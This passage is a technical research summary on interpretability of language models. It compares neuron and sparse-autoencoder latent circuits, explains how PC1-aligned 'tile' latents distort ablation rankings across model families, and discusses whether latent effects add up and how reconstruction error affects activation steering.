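Neurons belong to the model itself, so a circuit made of neurons has no reconstruction error. Researchers have mostly preferred latents because neuron circuits seemed too large. In Pythia-70M, for example, Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the performance.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller neuron circuits in Llama-3.1-8B, using the same kinds of sentences. About 200 MLP neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of *Llama Scope* latents, although the latent circuits could include error nodes.

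Arora and colleagues made this possible with two changes. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of an MLP's output as "neurons". They instead used the neurons inside the MLP, before the layer mixes them together, and this alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also estimated each neuron's effect with RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers when working backwards from the output. RelP closed the remaining gap with SAEs. Some of the apparent advantage of SAE latents had therefore come from a weak baseline.

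These results come from simple template sentences. Also, a complete circuit is not necessarily understandable. Human raters in Marks and colleagues' study found latents significantly more interpretable than neurons. But Arora and colleagues found small, readable groups of neurons that represent steps such as getting from a city to its state, and changing these neurons changes the model's answer. Neuron circuits can also help check comparisons between models. If one model's circuit is larger than another's when built from latents but not when built from neurons, the SAEs may have caused the difference.

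### Latents that cancel each other out

Many studies ablate every latent and examine only those with the largest effects. In models with massive activations, which latents rank highest can depend mostly on how the SAE happens to reconstruct the first principal component (PC1).

An SAE can build PC1 from several latents that each point only partly along it and whose other components cancel. Delisle and Tan call such latents tiles. For example, two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), where the first coordinate is along PC1, can together build a component of size a. If one is ablated, that component is halved, and the remaining latent adds a vector of length 0.67a at right angles to PC1 that was not in the original activation.

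Real SAEs use dozens of tiles at once. For example, suppose 60 tiles jointly build a component of 3,000 along PC1, and each tile has a squared cosine of 0.05 with PC1. Each tile then contributes 50 along PC1 and 218 orthogonal to it. If the ordinary variance between tokens is 4,000, a typical token's content has a length of about √4,000, or 63. Ablating a single tile therefore leaves an uncancelled vector more than three times as long as the typical content, and the loss rises sharply even if the tile represents nothing meaningful.

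To test this explanation, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each important latent along PC1, or only the part outside it. The table gives the rise in loss, in nats, for the 50 most important latents in Qwen-2.5-7B:

| What they removed | One latent at a time, effects summed | All 50 together |
|---|---|---|
| Whole latents | 5.50 | 5.65 |
| Only the parts along PC1 | 0.28 | 4.43 |
| Only the parts outside PC1 | 5.07 | 1.98 |

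When they ablated latents one at a time, nearly all the damage came from removing the parts outside PC1, as expected if ablation breaks the cancellation between latents. When they ablated all 50 together, many of the parts that cancel each other were removed together, and most of the damage came from losing PC1.

Keeping e would not solve this problem. The researcher subtracts the same vector z_j d_j from x as from x̂, so the other tiles' contributions remain in either case.

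### Why the same ranking behaves differently across families

Each training run builds PC1 from different tiles, so a tile rarely has a match in another run. Tiles make up only about 1 percent of live latents, but in the most affected models they dominate the top of the ranking. The table shows how many latents have a match in another training run, and the average rise in loss from ablating one of the top 50. "After exclusion" means that Delisle and Tan ranked only latents whose squared cosine with PC1 was below 0.01.

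| Model | All latents matched | Top 50 matched | Top 50 matched, after exclusion | Average effect, top 50 | Average effect, after exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 47% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 0.097 | 0.013 |
| Pythia-160M | 49% | 13% | 87% | 0.069 | 0.018 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 63% | 6% | 90% | 0.054 | 0.006 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62% | 4% | 96% | 0.040 | 0.005 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 48% | 6% | 95% | 0.110 | 0.018 |
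| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58% | 87% | 96% | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 92% | 92% | 0.018 | 0.015 |

In the first five models, about 47 of the top 50 latents have no match in another run. In the two Gemma models, the most important latents are more reproducible than the rest. Under the ranking, Qwen's top latents matter seven times as much on average as Gemma-2-2B's, and a researcher might conclude that Qwen depends on a few critical features. After the exclusion, the ratio is about two.

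PC1's share of the variance predicts most of this pattern, since it is lowest in the Gemma models. But Llama-3.1-8B is much less affected than GPT-2, although PC1's share is about the same in both. Delisle and Tan point out that Llama's tiles are active almost only at the first token. This can't fully explain the difference, because PC1's dominance in GPT-2 also depends on the first token. When they left that token out of the loss used to rank GPT-2's latents, the percentage of top latents with a match rose from 5.5 to 70, without retraining.

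The result for the Gemma models depends on how importance is measured. When Delisle and Tan ranked latents by strength times gradient, an estimate that takes little compute and is similar to those used for circuits, only 16 percent of the top 50 in Gemma-2-9B had a match. The share also depends on the value that replaces the latent's strength. When they used another of the latent's own active values instead of zero, the share was 83 percent in GPT-2 but only 27.5 percent in Pythia-1.4B.

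Excluding PC1-aligned latents removes 0.7 to 3.9 percent of live latents from the ranking and leaves the SAE unchanged, so it is easy to apply to released SAEs. Training with PC1 bypassed, however, requires a new SAE.

### Steering with latents from the corrected ranking

A reproducible list of latents is not necessarily a useful one, so Delisle and Tan also tested whether the corrected ranking finds better latents for steering. They took a sentence with a singular subject and a "donor" sentence with a plural one, or the reverse. From the top 50, they selected up to five latents and copied over the donor's strengths:

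x′ = x + λ Σ (z_j(donor) − z_j(original)) d_j

Here x is the intact activation, so the edit leaves e unchanged. With λ = 1 the latents take on the donor's strengths, and λ = 2 doubles the change. An edit succeeded if it switched the model's preference between "is" and "are", and if copying from a sentence that differed only in another noun did not switch it.

| Model | Original top 50 | After exclusion | After exclusion, λ = 2 |
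|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 49.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 72.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 78.7% |

With the exclusion, steering latents can control verb agreement at least sometimes in all four models, whereas without it the models seem to differ completely in whether this is possible. Doubling the change narrows the gap between models further. Replacing the selected latents with their matches from another training run gave almost the same success rates.

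The exclusion does not always help. None of the rankings worked in Pythia-160M. In a separate experiment that edited x̂ instead of x, the success rate after exclusion was 67 percent in Pythia-1.4B but zero in Pythia-6.9B. On the task of choosing which of two people receives an object, it was 12 percent in GPT-2 and below 4 percent in the other models. The two experiments used different sentences and selection rules, so comparing them doesn't show whether keeping e makes steering more or less effective.

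### Whether effects add up, and whether FVU predicts it

Researchers who base an explanation on several latents often assume that the latents' separate effects add up. Ma and colleagues tested this while keeping e fixed. They took the 16 strongest latents at one token, removed random subsets of them, and recorded a behaviour such as the preference for the correct verb. They fitted an additive model, with a constant effect for each latent, to 256 subsets and tested it on 128 others.

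In the later layers of Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the sum of single effects left only 1.5 to 8.2 percent of the variation unexplained on the median prompt for six behaviours. For three of these behaviours, it left 11 to 28 percent unexplained at the earliest layers tested. Adding terms for pairs of latents improved the predicted ranking of subsets in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour.

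Ma and colleagues then compared six SAEs at layer 17 of Gemma-3 1B, to see whether a lower FVU goes with more predictable joint effects. They used two measures of failure. Sign error is the share of subsets for which the sum wrongly predicts whether removal raises or lowers the behaviour score. Selection regret is how far the subset with the highest predicted score falls short of the best one tested. The table gives the correlation of each with FVU and with non-additivity, the share of variation that the sum leaves unexplained:

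| Correlation between | Copying a name | Subject–verb agreement | Identifying the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign error and FVU | −0.080 | −0.114 | −0.013 |
| Regret and FVU | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Sign error and non-additivity | 0.269 | 0.430 | 0.396 |
| Regret and non-additivity | 0.220 | 0.235 | 0.199 |

FVU is nearly useless as a predictor here, and its correlations with sign error are slightly negative. This is less surprising because FVU measures what the latents leave out, and Ma and colleagues kept that part, e, fixed. FVU might matter more in an experiment that discarded e. The correlations with non-additivity are also somewhat inflated, since all these quantities come from the same held-out subsets. Still, a low FVU at this site isn't evidence that single ablations will predict the effect of changing several latents together.

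The effects of adding new directions were much harder to predict than the effects of removing contributions already present. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1-8B, spread over layers 12 to 30, and tested 1,024 combinations on 1,400 exam questions. Summing the directions' individual effects left 64 percent of the variation in accuracy unexplained. Including terms for pairs of directions lowered this to 39 percent overall, but made the predictions worse in some subjects, such as law.

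### Adding a direction to the intact activation

The simplest form of steering adds a multiple of a latent's direction, αd, to the original activation, giving x + αd = x̂ + e + αd. At α = 0 the model is unchanged, so there is no delta loss. If the researcher instead edits the latents and splices in the new reconstruction, e is left out. This makes the output worse even before steering has any effect, and some of the damage may look like a side effect of steering. Adding αd avoids the reconstruction error if the question is only what happens when the activation moves a given distance along d.

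The error matters again when a researcher uses the latent's measured strength to decide how far to move the activation. Suppose the researcher wants to set a concept's component to 1.0, and the latent reads 0.6 because the SAE captures only 60 percent of the component. The researcher adds 0.4, but the component was already 1.0, so it becomes 1.4.

Copying strengths from a donor sentence has the opposite problem, because an SAE that captures 60 percent of the difference between two sentences moves the activation only 60 percent of the way. This could greatly reduce success rates. In Gemma-2-2B, the agreement edits worked 65 percent of the time at full strength but only 0.3 percent at half strength. Two equally steerable models could therefore have very different success rates if their SAEs capture different shares of the concept. Testing a range of strengths in each model would help reveal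 this.

The choice of scale also affects comparisons between families, since adding a vector of length 10 is a much larger intervention in a model with small activations. Dividing by the average activation length only partly solves this, because massive activations can inflate the average. The typical length of the activation outside PC1 is a safer unit. Steering can only test directions the researcher has, so concepts without a latent go untested. If d is a tile, or covers only part of a concept, a failed edit is weak evidence that the model does not use the concept.

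Reconstruction error can also affect how a researcher measures the result of steering. If steering at layer 10 seems to activate few latents at layer 20, the rest of the response may be in the layer 20 reconstruction error. The researcher can avoid depending on the layer 20 SAE's reconstruction by measuring the change in the model's output, or by projecting the full layer 20 activation onto the directions of interest.
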